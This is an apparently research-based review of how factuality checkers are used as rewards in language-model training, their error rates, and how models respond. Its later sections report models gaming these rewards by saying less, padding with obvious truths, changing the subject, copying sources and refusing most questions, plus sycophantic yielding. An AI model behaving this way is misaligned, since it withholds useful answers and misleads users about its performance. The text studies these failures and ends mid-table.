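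The original accuracy figures for these checkers are a poor guide to their use in training. Min and colleagues reported that automatic versions of FActScore came within 2 percentage points of the human-labeled score for each of three language models. But each score is an average over many biographies, so wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out. Even random labels would have come within 7.5 points of the human-labeled score for InstructGPT. ChatGPT classified individual claims more accurately than a smaller checker did, but its average was often less accurate because most of its mistakes were in the same direction. A reward has to be accurate for individual answers, so cancellation helps much less. The best version of the checker also depended on which model had written the biographies, and training changes that model.

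Later audits compared verdicts on individual claims. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had three people with full internet access check 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with the majority verdict on 70.0% of the claims and SAFE on 84.5%. The researchers' own checker, BAFE, reached 89.3% by checking Wikipedia first and using Google only for claims Wikipedia did not support.

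*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that VeriScore matched the annotators' consensus on 84% of claims. Its verdicts were correct for 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If all three figures describe the same claims, VeriScore accepted about 59% of them although about 72% were true, which means it rejected roughly one in five true claims and accepted about one in sixteen false ones.

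A smaller test in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) was less favourable. VeriScore agreed with human annotators on 69% of claims about academic subjects. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.27, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. These figures may overstate VeriScore's accuracy, because the annotators worked mainly from the same search results it had used, and misleading results could have led both to the same mistake.

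| Checker | Claims it counts | Evidence | Agreement with people in later audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Every atomic claim | Wikipedia article on the subject | 70% (2025) |
| SAFE | Atomic claims it considers relevant | Google results, five searches per claim by default | 84% (2025) |
| VeriScore | Verifiable claims only | Google results, one search per claim | 84% and 69% (2026) |

The audits used different claims and annotators, so the table can't show whether SAFE or VeriScore is more accurate. Annotators also disagree with each other. On arts and humanities claims in the 2026 test, they gave the same verdict 73% of the time, but this was barely better than chance (0.06 on the same scale) because one verdict made up most of the labels. Agreement was much better in the life sciences, at 0.57. We can't show that a checker is accurate on a subject where careful people disagree about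 the right verdicts.

### Claims that lose their context

Some errors arise when a checker splits a text into separate claims. Zhao and colleagues give the example of "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which nobody can check without knowing which film. Splitting can also drop a qualification. "Antibiotics don't help with flu unless a bacterial infection follows" is good advice, but a checker that extracts only the first half changes its meaning.

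Language models can now split fact-dense text into claims quite reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from biographies and texts about science and geography. Only one claim misstated the original, 13 lacked necessary context, and the model missed three others.

But splitting too finely can also reduce accuracy. *CREDENCE* (2026) compared its own splitting method with FActScore's on five public fact-checking datasets. FActScore's method was less accurate on all five, by 1 to 22 percentage points. The researchers attribute the difference to noise from unnecessary splitting.

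Some claims can't be divided. Song and colleagues cite a statement that a championship victory solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. A checker can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without establishing whether the victory solidified the reputation. Explanations and advice contain many claims like this, so a checker that works on biographies may do much worse on an explanation of why antibiotics don't cure flu.

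### Missing, conflicting and outdated evidence

A claim that a checker calls unsupported may still be true. Song and colleagues asked people to compare 320 claims with the search results VeriScore had found. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%, nearly always because they didn't address some part of the claim. VeriScore puts inconclusive and contradicted claims in the same category, so most of the claims it penalises haven't been shown to be false.

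The researchers searched extensively but found no evidence for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. A checker can also fail to verify simpler claims because it searches the wrong source. For example, an actor's Wikipedia article may not name the director of a film the actor appeared in, although the film's article does.

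The source used to check claims can matter as much as the model being tested. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked claims from biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points for the training methods that produced long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. A developer who compared methods using only one source could pick the wrong method.

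Directly conflicting evidence was much rarer, at 2% of the 320 claims. Min and colleagues found a conflict within a single Wikipedia article, whose table listed one award for the film *Kick* while its text referred to several. Conflicts are probably more common on disputed questions, which these tests mostly avoid. A checker may also find clear support in an outdated page for a claim that is no longer true, such as one that names a former health minister as the current one.

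Errors like these are systematic, so they do more harm than random errors, which would partly average out over many training answers. VeriScore tends to accept claims that closely match encyclopedic text and to reject long claims that require expertise or several documents. A model trained on its outputs could learn to avoid unusual or complicated truths as well as falsehoods.

### True claims that mislead

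Checking each claim separately would miss some deception, even if every verdict were correct. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from summaries of books and television episodes. A language model divided each summary into events, shuffled them and wrote a new summary in the changed order. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

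The researchers measured how often a checker scored an accurate summary above a misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore scored 50.5%, and GPT-4o mini reached only 64.2% when it compared the whole summary with the source. The researchers' own checker, DoveScore, works claim by claim but also checks the order of events. It beat the other claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

These cases were deliberately constructed, and newer models would probably do better at reading the whole text. But no improvement in judging isolated claims would help FActScore, because splitting the text removes the order. Order also matters in a patient's history. "She took the antibiotic and developed a rash" suggests a possible allergy, while the reverse order does not.

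### Omissions and the problem of recall

Precision also does not measure what an answer leaves out. Each claim can be true even when the main event is missing. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she became queen.

Leaving things out tends to improve a model's precision score. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at around 500. To test whether early mistakes were causing later ones, they inserted a false first sentence, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before. The main cause was that the model used its most reliable knowledge first and then had to add less reliable details. Precision scores for short and long answers are therefore not directly comparable.

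The obvious remedy is to measure recall, the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. But there is no complete list of facts that belong in a biography, let alone in advice about a fever. SAFE and VeriScore substitute a target number of claims, K. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them,

precision P = S / T
recall R = min( S / K, 1 )
F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is zero if S is zero. Compare a short answer with 10 claims, all supported, and a long one with 30 claims, of which 20 are supported. The choice of K decides which one is better:

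| Target K | 10 of 10 supported | 20 of 30 supported |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE bases K on the length people prefer. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they test. The median was 32 for one set of factual questions and 11 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Adding a wordy model to the comparison can therefore raise the target for all the others. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta called the constant "semi-arbitrary" and reported the number of supported claims instead, but Luo and colleagues still set K from a median in 2026.

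Reporting the measures separately at least makes the trade-off visible. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, published for the release of GPT-5, shows that the main non-reasoning version of GPT-5 got a smaller share of its claims wrong than GPT-4o (9.6%, compared with 12.9%), but also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9, compared with 6.8). The chart also gives the share of responses with at least one major error, which fell from 20.6% to 11.6%. This measure partly corrects for treating all claims as equally important.

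Counting correct claims doesn't show whether they answer the question. VeriScore counts supported claims even if they are irrelevant or repeated. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered the precision of methods that produced long answers by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more varied requests.

The rubrics that Wang, Yang and colleagues wrote for each question define recall better, because they list the points an answer needs. A rubric would include the missing part of Mary's life if its author had thought of it. Rubrics in effect replace a search for every relevant fact with a judgment about which facts matter, and that judgment also needs to be checked for accuracy.

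### How small errors add up

How much a checker's mistakes matter depends on how the reward combines its verdicts. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, and that each mistake is independent of the others. With a reward based on precision, an entirely true answer scores 98% on average, whatever its length. With a reward that gives no credit if any claim fails, the chance that a true answer with n claims passes is

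0.98ⁿ

A checker that wrongly flags 2% of true claims, and rejects any answer with a flagged claim, will reject an entirely true 40-claim answer 55% of the time and a 10-claim one 18% of the time. A perfect checker would have the same 55% and 18% rejection rates for a model that gets 2% of its claims wrong. To pass 90% of entirely true 40-claim answers, a checker could wrongly flag no more than about one true claim in 380.

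A reward this noisy can still distinguish true answers from false ones. If the checker also catches 90% of false claims, a 40-claim answer with one error passes about 5% of the time, compared with 45% for one with no errors. The more serious distortion is that a short true answer passes almost twice as often as a long true one, so training would favour brevity even if the model never made a mistake.

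In practice, a checker's errors are not independent. A missing source may cause it to reject several true claims in one answer and none in another. At the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more true answers with no claim wrongly rejected than independent errors would. The calculation applies most directly to the support-only reward that Wang, Yang and colleagues tested, which requires every factual sentence to pass.

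The calculation applies to Binary RAR only by analogy, because Chen, Asai and colleagues have the checker give a single verdict on the whole response. A longer response still gives the checker more chances to report a contradiction that isn't there. The relevant measure is the share of entirely true answers that the checker rejects at each length.

### What general quality judges miss

A developer could avoid splitting and searching by asking a strong language model to rate the whole answer, but such a rating may hardly reflect factual errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues compared two answers to the same request, one of which contained a factual error. The quality judge gave that answer the lower score, but fixing the error raised its score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The lower score was apparently due mainly to the answer being less detailed than the other.

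This is a single case, but it fits their training experiment, in which rewarding high ratings from the judge slightly increased errors in long answers. It also shows why it is not enough to test whether a checker prefers the more accurate of two different answers. The answers may also differ in style and detail, so the checker can pick the more accurate one because of those differences.

Judging is easier when a short answer can be compared with a known correct one, but different judges can still give different labels. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, replacing the judge changed up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA, although the largest differences between training methods remained.

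### Reward models that question the source

A checker can also rely too heavily on its documents. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness, meaning agreement with the supplied documents, from correctness. In its example, a model is asked when George Orwell wrote *1984*. A document gives 1949 as the publication date, and the model answers that Orwell wrote the book in 1949. He had finished it in 1948, so the document is right but doesn't answer the question.

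They trained a reward model to handle such cases, using questions from Tencent's search engine. One annotator labeled whether each sentence of an answer was faithful to the documents. Another consulted further sources, labeled whether the sentence was correct and explained why. The reward model learned to output a faithfulness label, then the reasoning, then a correctness label. It can therefore reject a sentence that repeats an outdated page, or accept a true one that the documents don't support.

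After this supervised training, the researchers used GRPO to reward the model for accurate verdicts. Correctness counted twice as much as faithfulness, and the model received a bonus for catching incorrect sentences. Most sentences in the data were correct, and without the bonus the model became worse at finding the incorrect ones.

The table gives each reward model's F1 score for finding incorrect sentences. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are incorrect with the share of incorrect sentences that the model flags. A perfect score is 1.

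| Reward model | F1 on incorrect sentences |
|---|---|
| Trained on whole-answer scores | 0.26 |
| Trained on sentence verdicts | 0.32 |
| Faithfulness, reasoning, then correctness | 0.34 |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 0.34 |

An F1 of 0.34 is low. If precision and recall were equal, about two-thirds of the sentences the reward model flagged would be correct, and it would miss about two-thirds of the incorrect ones. Even so, Ma and colleagues report that training with this model and a separate one that rewarded usefulness improved the correctness of answers by up to 30.3%. A weak signal can evidently be useful when training averages it over many answers.

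The reward model has to rely on its own knowledge to judge when to overrule a document, and it may share misconceptions with the model it is training. If both had learned that antibiotics cure flu, the reward model might overrule a page that says they don't. The F1 score doesn't measure this risk.

### What checking costs

Accuracy competes with speed and cost. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for people to check one biography. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, which ran without parallel processing, the more accurate automatic checkers took far longer than FActScore:

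| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

More searching doesn't always make fact-checking more accurate. BAFE ran one search per claim and was more accurate than SAFE, which ran five. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates and sometimes added distracting material.

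Online reinforcement learning requires checking the factuality of every new answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, or about 16,000 in total. Checking them one after another would take 22 days with the original VeriScore, at two minutes per answer, but no more than about 22 hours with Meta's version, which takes less than five seconds per answer. To reach that speed, the checker needed 32 high-end GPUs, as many as the researchers used to update the model.

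Other designs reduce the work of checking. Binary RAR uses stored documents and reads each answer only once, which made checking two to four times as fast as with VeriScore. *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to extract and judge all the claims in roughly one pass. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the checking model is confident. Skipping the search saves time but again relies on what the checking model learned in training.

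Small checkers lose accuracy mainly on claims that require combining several facts. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that MiniCheck, a specialised checker with 7 billion parameters, was much less accurate on such claims than the best large model of the time. Training it on synthetic examples of multi-step reasoning improved its accuracy on them without reducing it elsewhere.

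### What would show that a checker is good enough

No single agreement figure can settle whether factuality can be measured accurately enough to train on, partly because the test data contain errors. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. In one ambiguous example, the verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth.

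A convincing test would use answers from the model in training, labeled by people who can consult sources beyond the checker's search results. It would report separately how often the checker rejects true claims and how often it accepts false ones, broken down by subject, answer length and how obscure the topic is. VeriScore's overall agreement of 84%, for example, does not show that it tends to reject true claims. That tendency matters most to a developer whose reward gives an answer no credit if a single claim fails the check.

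The test should also match how training uses the checker. GRPO and DPO compare answers to the same prompt, so a checker that ranks whole models correctly may still choose poorly between two answers from one model. Inserting known errors is a good way to test this, because the rest of the answer stays the same. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) uses errors written by a language model and checked by human experts. It also describes an earlier test in which two common measures of word overlap sometimes gave higher scores to summaries with more errors. A checker suitable for training should lower its score for each important error, restore it when someone fixes the error, and leave it unchanged when someone only rewords the answer. Removing an essential fact would similarly test whether the checker detects omissions.

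Finally, people should check answers from before and after training, since a checker that was accurate at first may fail on the new kinds of answer training produces. Tian and colleagues did this in 2023 for biographies and medical questions, and the human checks confirmed the improvement. That is the best reason to think checkers are already good enough for short factual claims on familiar subjects. There is no comparable evidence here for open-ended advice, where claims are harder to separate and omissions matter more. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues left out human checks because of the cost, which they put at $4 per answer. At that price, checking 200 answers before training and 200 afterwards would cost $1,600.

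## How models earn factuality rewards without giving better answers

Even a perfect fact-checker could reward a poor answer, because true claims can be irrelevant or leave out the most important point. Training reinforces any change that raises the score, whether or not it helps the user. Researchers have seen models say less, state truths too obvious to be useful, change the subject and decline to answer. Saying less and declining are the hardest to judge, because both are sometimes the right response to uncertainty.

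### Saying less

The simplest way to avoid errors is to make fewer claims. When Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded a DeepSeek-based Llama model only for fully supported answers, its answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones. The final model still made only 8.6 claims per answer, down from 19.4 before training. The share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, while the coverage score fell from 36.4% to 16.3%.

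A reward that also included small bonuses for detail and quality produced a more extreme result when the same model wrote biographies from memory. According to one of the two judges, the share of fully supported biographies rose from zero to 41%. But they contained fewer than three claims on average, down from 13, and covered almost none of the points in the rubrics. (The other judge put the share at 16%.)

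Scoring rules can hide whether a model's answers have improved. In their 2025 experiments, Wang, Yang and colleagues counted an answer with no claims, such as a refusal, as fully correct. By that measure, Qwen3-4B's share of correct biographies rose from 5.0% to 44.2% after training. The trained model refused about 30% of these requests, so refusals may account for roughly two-thirds of its correct answers.

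Binary RAR can also lead to very short answers if the KL penalty is weak. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with a coefficient of 0.001, answers became brief and uninformative and did worse on AlpacaEval, while a coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. They don't name the model in this test, but it was presumably Qwen3-4B, since their main experiment used 0.003 for that model and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B. A penalty strong enough for one model may therefore be too weak for another, and the problem won't be visible in the reward.

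Shorter answers are not always worse, though. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B's biographies lost more than half their claims but almost no correct ones, as unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5. The model's AlpacaEval score stayed almost stable, partly because the researchers stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

Models can also lose detail when there is no reward to game. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) estimated how uncertain a model was about each claim in a set of human-written training answers, then removed the most uncertain quarter of the claims before supervised fine-tuning. In one comparison, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's biographies from 50.2% to 70.5% but lowered their informativeness score, measured by comparison with a fixed baseline, from 15.6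 to 10.0. The larger Qwen2.5-14B became more accurate in every setting. It also became more informative in many of them, probably because it had learned more facts and so had less to leave out.

### True statements that don't help

A reward based on the share of true claims can also rise when a model adds obviously true claims. An answer with four supported claims out of five has a precision of 80%. Adding five obvious truths, such as "influenza is a common illness", raises it to 90% without correcting the error. Binary RAR gives both versions 0, so adding true claims doesn't raise the reward for an answer that contains an error.

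Chen, Asai and colleagues saw this difference in practice. The model they trained on VeriScore's continuous score drifted towards general, superficial statements, which probably contributed to its 12.5-point fall on AlpacaEval. They then tried three other rewards to find out which features of Binary RAR prevented this:

- The share of claims that the documents do not contradict. The model produced true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell.
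- VeriScore turned into a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5. The reward remained sensitive to style, and answers got worse.
- A rating from 0 to 10 by Binary RAR's own checker. Training exploited the checker's preference for certain styles.

Neither looking for contradictions nor using a pass-or-fail score was therefore enough on its own. Chen, Asai and colleagues credit the use of both a pass-or-fail score and a judgment of the whole response.

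A model can also answer an easier question than the one it was asked. In early experiments at Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes, who is best known for fighting John Lennon's deportation.

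*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced Meta's method and found similar answers. When asked about a garden designer called Diego Suarez, the model answered that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, it described the Shaolin Temple.

This raises Meta's reward because the reward's main term is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims. The guessed biography in the table has about as many supported and unsupported claims as the untrained model's average biography. The last reply gets the same score as the reply about garden designers.

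| Reply about an unfamiliar person | Supported claims | Main term of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know who that is" | 0 of 0 | 0 |
| A guessed biography | 12 of 28 | 0.41 |
| Facts about the person's profession | 13 of 13 | 0.93 |

A model earns more reward by changing the subject than by guessing or admitting ignorance. Meta's quality judge adds at most 0.1 to the reward, which is too little to change that ranking.

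It is less clear how often training leads to this. In the reproduction, 36% of the biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims. The other methods that produced long answers had rates at least as high, so this reward did not make irrelevant claims unusually common. The true rates are probably lower, because human reviewers agreed with only 55% of the automatic filter's "irrelevant" labels. The reproduction also used only about a tenth of Meta's training steps, so full training might have a larger effect.

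Meta's own tests give stronger evidence. Adding a small reward for detail to the main term improved both measures of factuality, raising precision from 69.7% to 74.5% and the number of supported claims from 30.0 to 38.3. But GPT-4o chose the resulting answers over the original model's only 36.9% of the time, down from 43.5% without the detail reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the extra claims were general statements less relevant to the question.

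When a model answers from supplied documents, it can also earn rewards for faithfulness by copying them, because a copied sentence always agrees with its source, even if it doesn't answer the question. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that models learn to exploit these rewards during training, and that common defences only lead to other forms of gaming.

### When "I don't know" earns full marks

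Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same reward as a correct answer, so the reward alone never gives the model an incentive to answer, unlike the rewards with a confidence threshold described earlier. Only the KL penalty keeps the model from abstaining on everything.

The exact solution given earlier shows how this can work. With a coefficient as small as 0.001, ideal training removes almost all wrong answers and keeps the original ratio of correct answers to abstentions. Suppose a model answers each of two questions 100 times:

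| Question | Before training | After ideal training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90 right, 8 wrong, 2 abstentions | 98 right, 2 abstentions |
| Obscure | 1 right, 94 wrong, 5 abstentions | 17 right, 83 abstentions |

The model ends up answering the familiar question and usually abstaining on the obscure one, without anyone setting a threshold. This works only if the model already says "I don't know" occasionally, and real training only approximates the ideal. If a model drifted towards abstaining on questions it could answer, the reward would not correct it, because a correct answer and an abstention both earn 1.

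Qwen3-8B abstained selectively. On PopQA, it declined 55.2% of questions after training, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. If it had abstained that often at random, it would have lost about half of its 20 correct answers per 100 questions, but it lost only two or three. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it abstained on 27.5%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%.

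Accuracy on attempted questions can be very misleading when reported alone. KnowRL, one of the methods that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* examined, gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, so refusing earns a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below two-thirds. On 500 SimpleQA questions, KnowRL's published model raised accuracy on attempted questions from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its refusals rose from 10% to 93% and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

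The reward doesn't fully determine how often a model refuses, however. When the researchers retrained KnowRL, four runs ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. A fifth run, which used a lower learning rate and started with supervised fine-tuning, refused almost none.

Abstention may also depend on the prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed that instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. The prompts in the PopQA and GPQA tests of Binary RAR also included an instruction to abstain if unsure, so these tests don't show how often the model would abstain when a user asks a question without that instruction.

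### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can make models much less likely to refuse questions that can't be answered, an effect Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) call the hallucination tax. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, they trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. A correct answer earned 1 and anything else earned 0, including "I don't know", even though every prompt told the model to give that reply if it didn't know. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%, and the other three models refused no more than 1%.

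The researchers then made some of the training problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution, and gave a reward of 1 on these only if the model refused to answer. Making 10% of the training problems unsolvable raised the three larger models' refusal rates on unanswerable word problems to 79–85%. The smallest model reached only 4% and needed a larger share of unsolvable problems. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but by up to 10 points on a set of 40 competition questions.

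This caution carried over to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of these, compared with 1% after ordinary training. But Song, Shi and Zhao tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so their results don't show whether the model also began refusing factual questions it could answer.

Training meant to improve factuality can also make a model give more wrong answers. In the reproduction of Meta's method, the model declined 81% of SimpleQA questions and got 15% wrong before this training. Afterward, it declined 41% and got 53% wrong, while correct answers rose only from 3.4% to 5.2%. Nearly all of this change came from supervised fine-tuning on long answers, before reinforcement learning began.

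### What the remedies fix

Rewarding detail prevents very short answers but encourages padding. In 2025, Wang, Yang and colleagues tried a bonus based on the number of claims in an answer relative to the original model's answer. Answers eventually became longer, but this approach was the least accurate of those compared on all three tests of long answers.

Checks on relevance can reduce padding. Adding the quality judge to Meta's main reward made answers much more popular and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. In the shorter reproduction, the judge made no measurable difference. Wang, Yang and colleagues also found that a judge asked to reward more informative answers did not make answers much longer. They suspect it scored the trained model's brief, accurate answers above the original model's long, error-filled ones. *Copying Is Not Grounding* checks each sentence against the question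 alone and removes those that are trivially true. That should stop a model from earning credit for obvious statements, but it doesn't identify what an answer leaves out.

Coverage rubrics work best against omissions and changes of subject, because a model earns no coverage credit for facts about garden designers in general. They can't supply facts that a model lacks. For the DeepSeek-based Llama model, a reward split equally between full support and coverage raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 49.9%, close to the 51.2% reached by rewarding support alone. Coverage rose from 36.4% to 45.7% instead of falling. The gains were much smaller for Qwen3-4B.

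The KL penalty limits every kind of gaming, but it also limits improvements. *Copying Is Not Grounding* cites a finding that the penalty does not prevent gaming when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the reward occasionally overrates an answer enormously. Binary RAR avoids errors that large because it scores answers only 0 or 1, but the short answers under a weak penalty show that it still depends on choosing the right penalty strength.

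Two other proposals make caution more useful. Wu and colleagues keep uncertain claims in the training answers and list them after each answer, so that the model learns to keep the detail and tell users what to check. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang propose a reward for abstaining and explaining what information is missing, which gives users something they can act on rather than a bare "I don't know".

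### New knowledge or better selection

Most of the improvement from rewards that check claims comes from models choosing better what to say. Binary RAR barely changed the number of correct claims per biography or Qwen3-8B's accuracy when the model had to answer every question. Such rewards are unlikely to add much knowledge, because they indicate whether an answer passed but don't supply the correct fact.

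Some training does increase the number of correct answers. In the 2025 experiments by Wang, Yang and colleagues, training Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA questions raised its accuracy on other TriviaQA questions from 33.7% to 45.4%. This training couldn't have taught the model most of the facts in the test, so it probably became better at recalling what it had learned in pre-training. Its accuracy fell slightly on SimpleQA, which has more obscure questions.

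Meta's method is the strongest apparent exception, since it raised the number of supported claims per answer. Some of the additional claims may have been irrelevant, and even the relevant ones could reflect better recall. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* applied five factuality methods to the same starting model, and with its version of Meta's method, supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 10.1. None of the five methods gave a substantial overall gain, though all had smaller training budgets than in the original studies.

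Better selection still helps readers, since a biography with 5 unsupported claims is better than one with 21. But it can't supply missing knowledge. A model that never learned the right dose of a medicine can learn to withhold a wrong one, but it needs retrieval or further training on medical texts to give the right one.

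## Whether models trained to disagree still accept valid corrections

A model that doesn't know the right dose of a medicine can learn it from a user who has the leaflet, but only if it accepts the correction. Training a model to stand by its answers could make it reject valid corrections along with bad ones.

### Two reasons to change an answer

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two dialogues. In the first, a model correctly says that Brendan Canty is a musician, but changes its answer to poet when the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In the second, a model wrongly names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, then changes its answer to Bruch when the user supplies a reference note about Max Bruch's concerto.

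A simple count of changed answers would treat these two cases the same. Ma, Zou and colleagues therefore measure two rates:

unsupported yielding = right answers dropped under pressure / answers that were right at first
rational updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence / answers that were wrong at first

A good model rarely gives in to pressure but often accepts valid evidence. The researchers measured how often four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did each on TruthfulQA, PopQA, EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims that require several facts) and AQuA (algebra problems). The user applied pressure by suggesting a wrong answer and asking, "Are you sure?", and supplied evidence in a note supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference or as the user's own view.

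Before any further training, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned an average of 70.5% of its right answers under pressure, while Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17.1%. All four models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers when given a reference note. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, the models corrected only 40% to 56%.

### Training for resistance, updating or both

The researchers then used DPO to train each model in three ways: to resist pressure, to update on evidence, or to do both. The table gives the percentage-point change for Llama-3.1-8B when the evidence came as a reference note.

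| Dataset | Yielding, resistance training | Updating, resistance training | Yielding, joint training | Updating, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

The starkest case is EX-FEVER, where resistance training reduced yielding by 32.9 points but also reduced updating by 53.7 points, or by 48.9 points when the user presented the note as an opinion. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have counted this as a success. Training only for updating could increase both, as it did on AQuA, where Llama-3.1's updating rose by 15.0 points and its yielding by 11.7.

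Resistance training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and in 9 of those 12 it also reduced updating with at least one kind of note. Some of these changes were very small. TruthfulQA had only 120 test questions, so a fall of 3 points means about two questions. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since resistance training improved both of Llama-3.1's rates on PopQA.

Joint training improved both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations. It repaired the damage on EX-FEVER for Llama-3.1, but on AQuA the same model yielded more often than before training. Qwen3 was the hardest to improve. It yielded more on all four datasets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points, even when trained only to resist pressure. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred replies made it yield less on three of the four, so DPO may have contributed to the increase.

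The joint training data also had two weaknesses. For Llama-3.1, 875 pairs rewarded updating and only 336 rewarded resistance. Also, every bare objection challenged a right answer, and every note supported the right answer. A model could therefore fit these data perfectly by ignoring all bare objections and believing all notes, without judging whether the evidence was good.

### Training on arguments that may be right or wrong

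An older study, *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), avoided this weakness by having two small models debate trivia questions. The researchers generated several possible replies at each turn, scored each by how many right answers it contained or led to, and then used DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scoring replies. Half of the test cases offered a wrong answer to a model that had the right one, and the other half offered the right answer to a model that had a wrong one. The table gives Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on each half, in percent.

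| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Acceptance only | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Balanced training improved the model's ability both to keep right answers and to accept corrections, while training only for resistance nearly eliminated its ability to accept corrections. In some runs, the resistance-trained model stopped answering questions. Balanced training was less successful with Mistral-7B, which kept more of its right answers (53.0%, up from 25.3%) but accepted fewer corrections (59.2%, down from 65.6%).

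Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a smaller model trained this way decided whether to switch answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict its decision 96% of the time. How confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect. Comparing probabilities is a sensible rule when the model already gives the right answer some probability, but it works less well when the model gives the right answer very little, which is when a user's correction would be most valuable.

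Beigi and colleagues tested for the same problem after training models with SMART, their method that rewards reasoning steps that reduce uncertainty. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and had the user suggest the right answer while admitting to being unsure. The table shows what percentage of these suggestions each model accepted.

| Model | Prompt to think step by step | Plain anti-sycophancy fine-tuning | GRPO | SMART |
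|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 75.2 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 72.1 |
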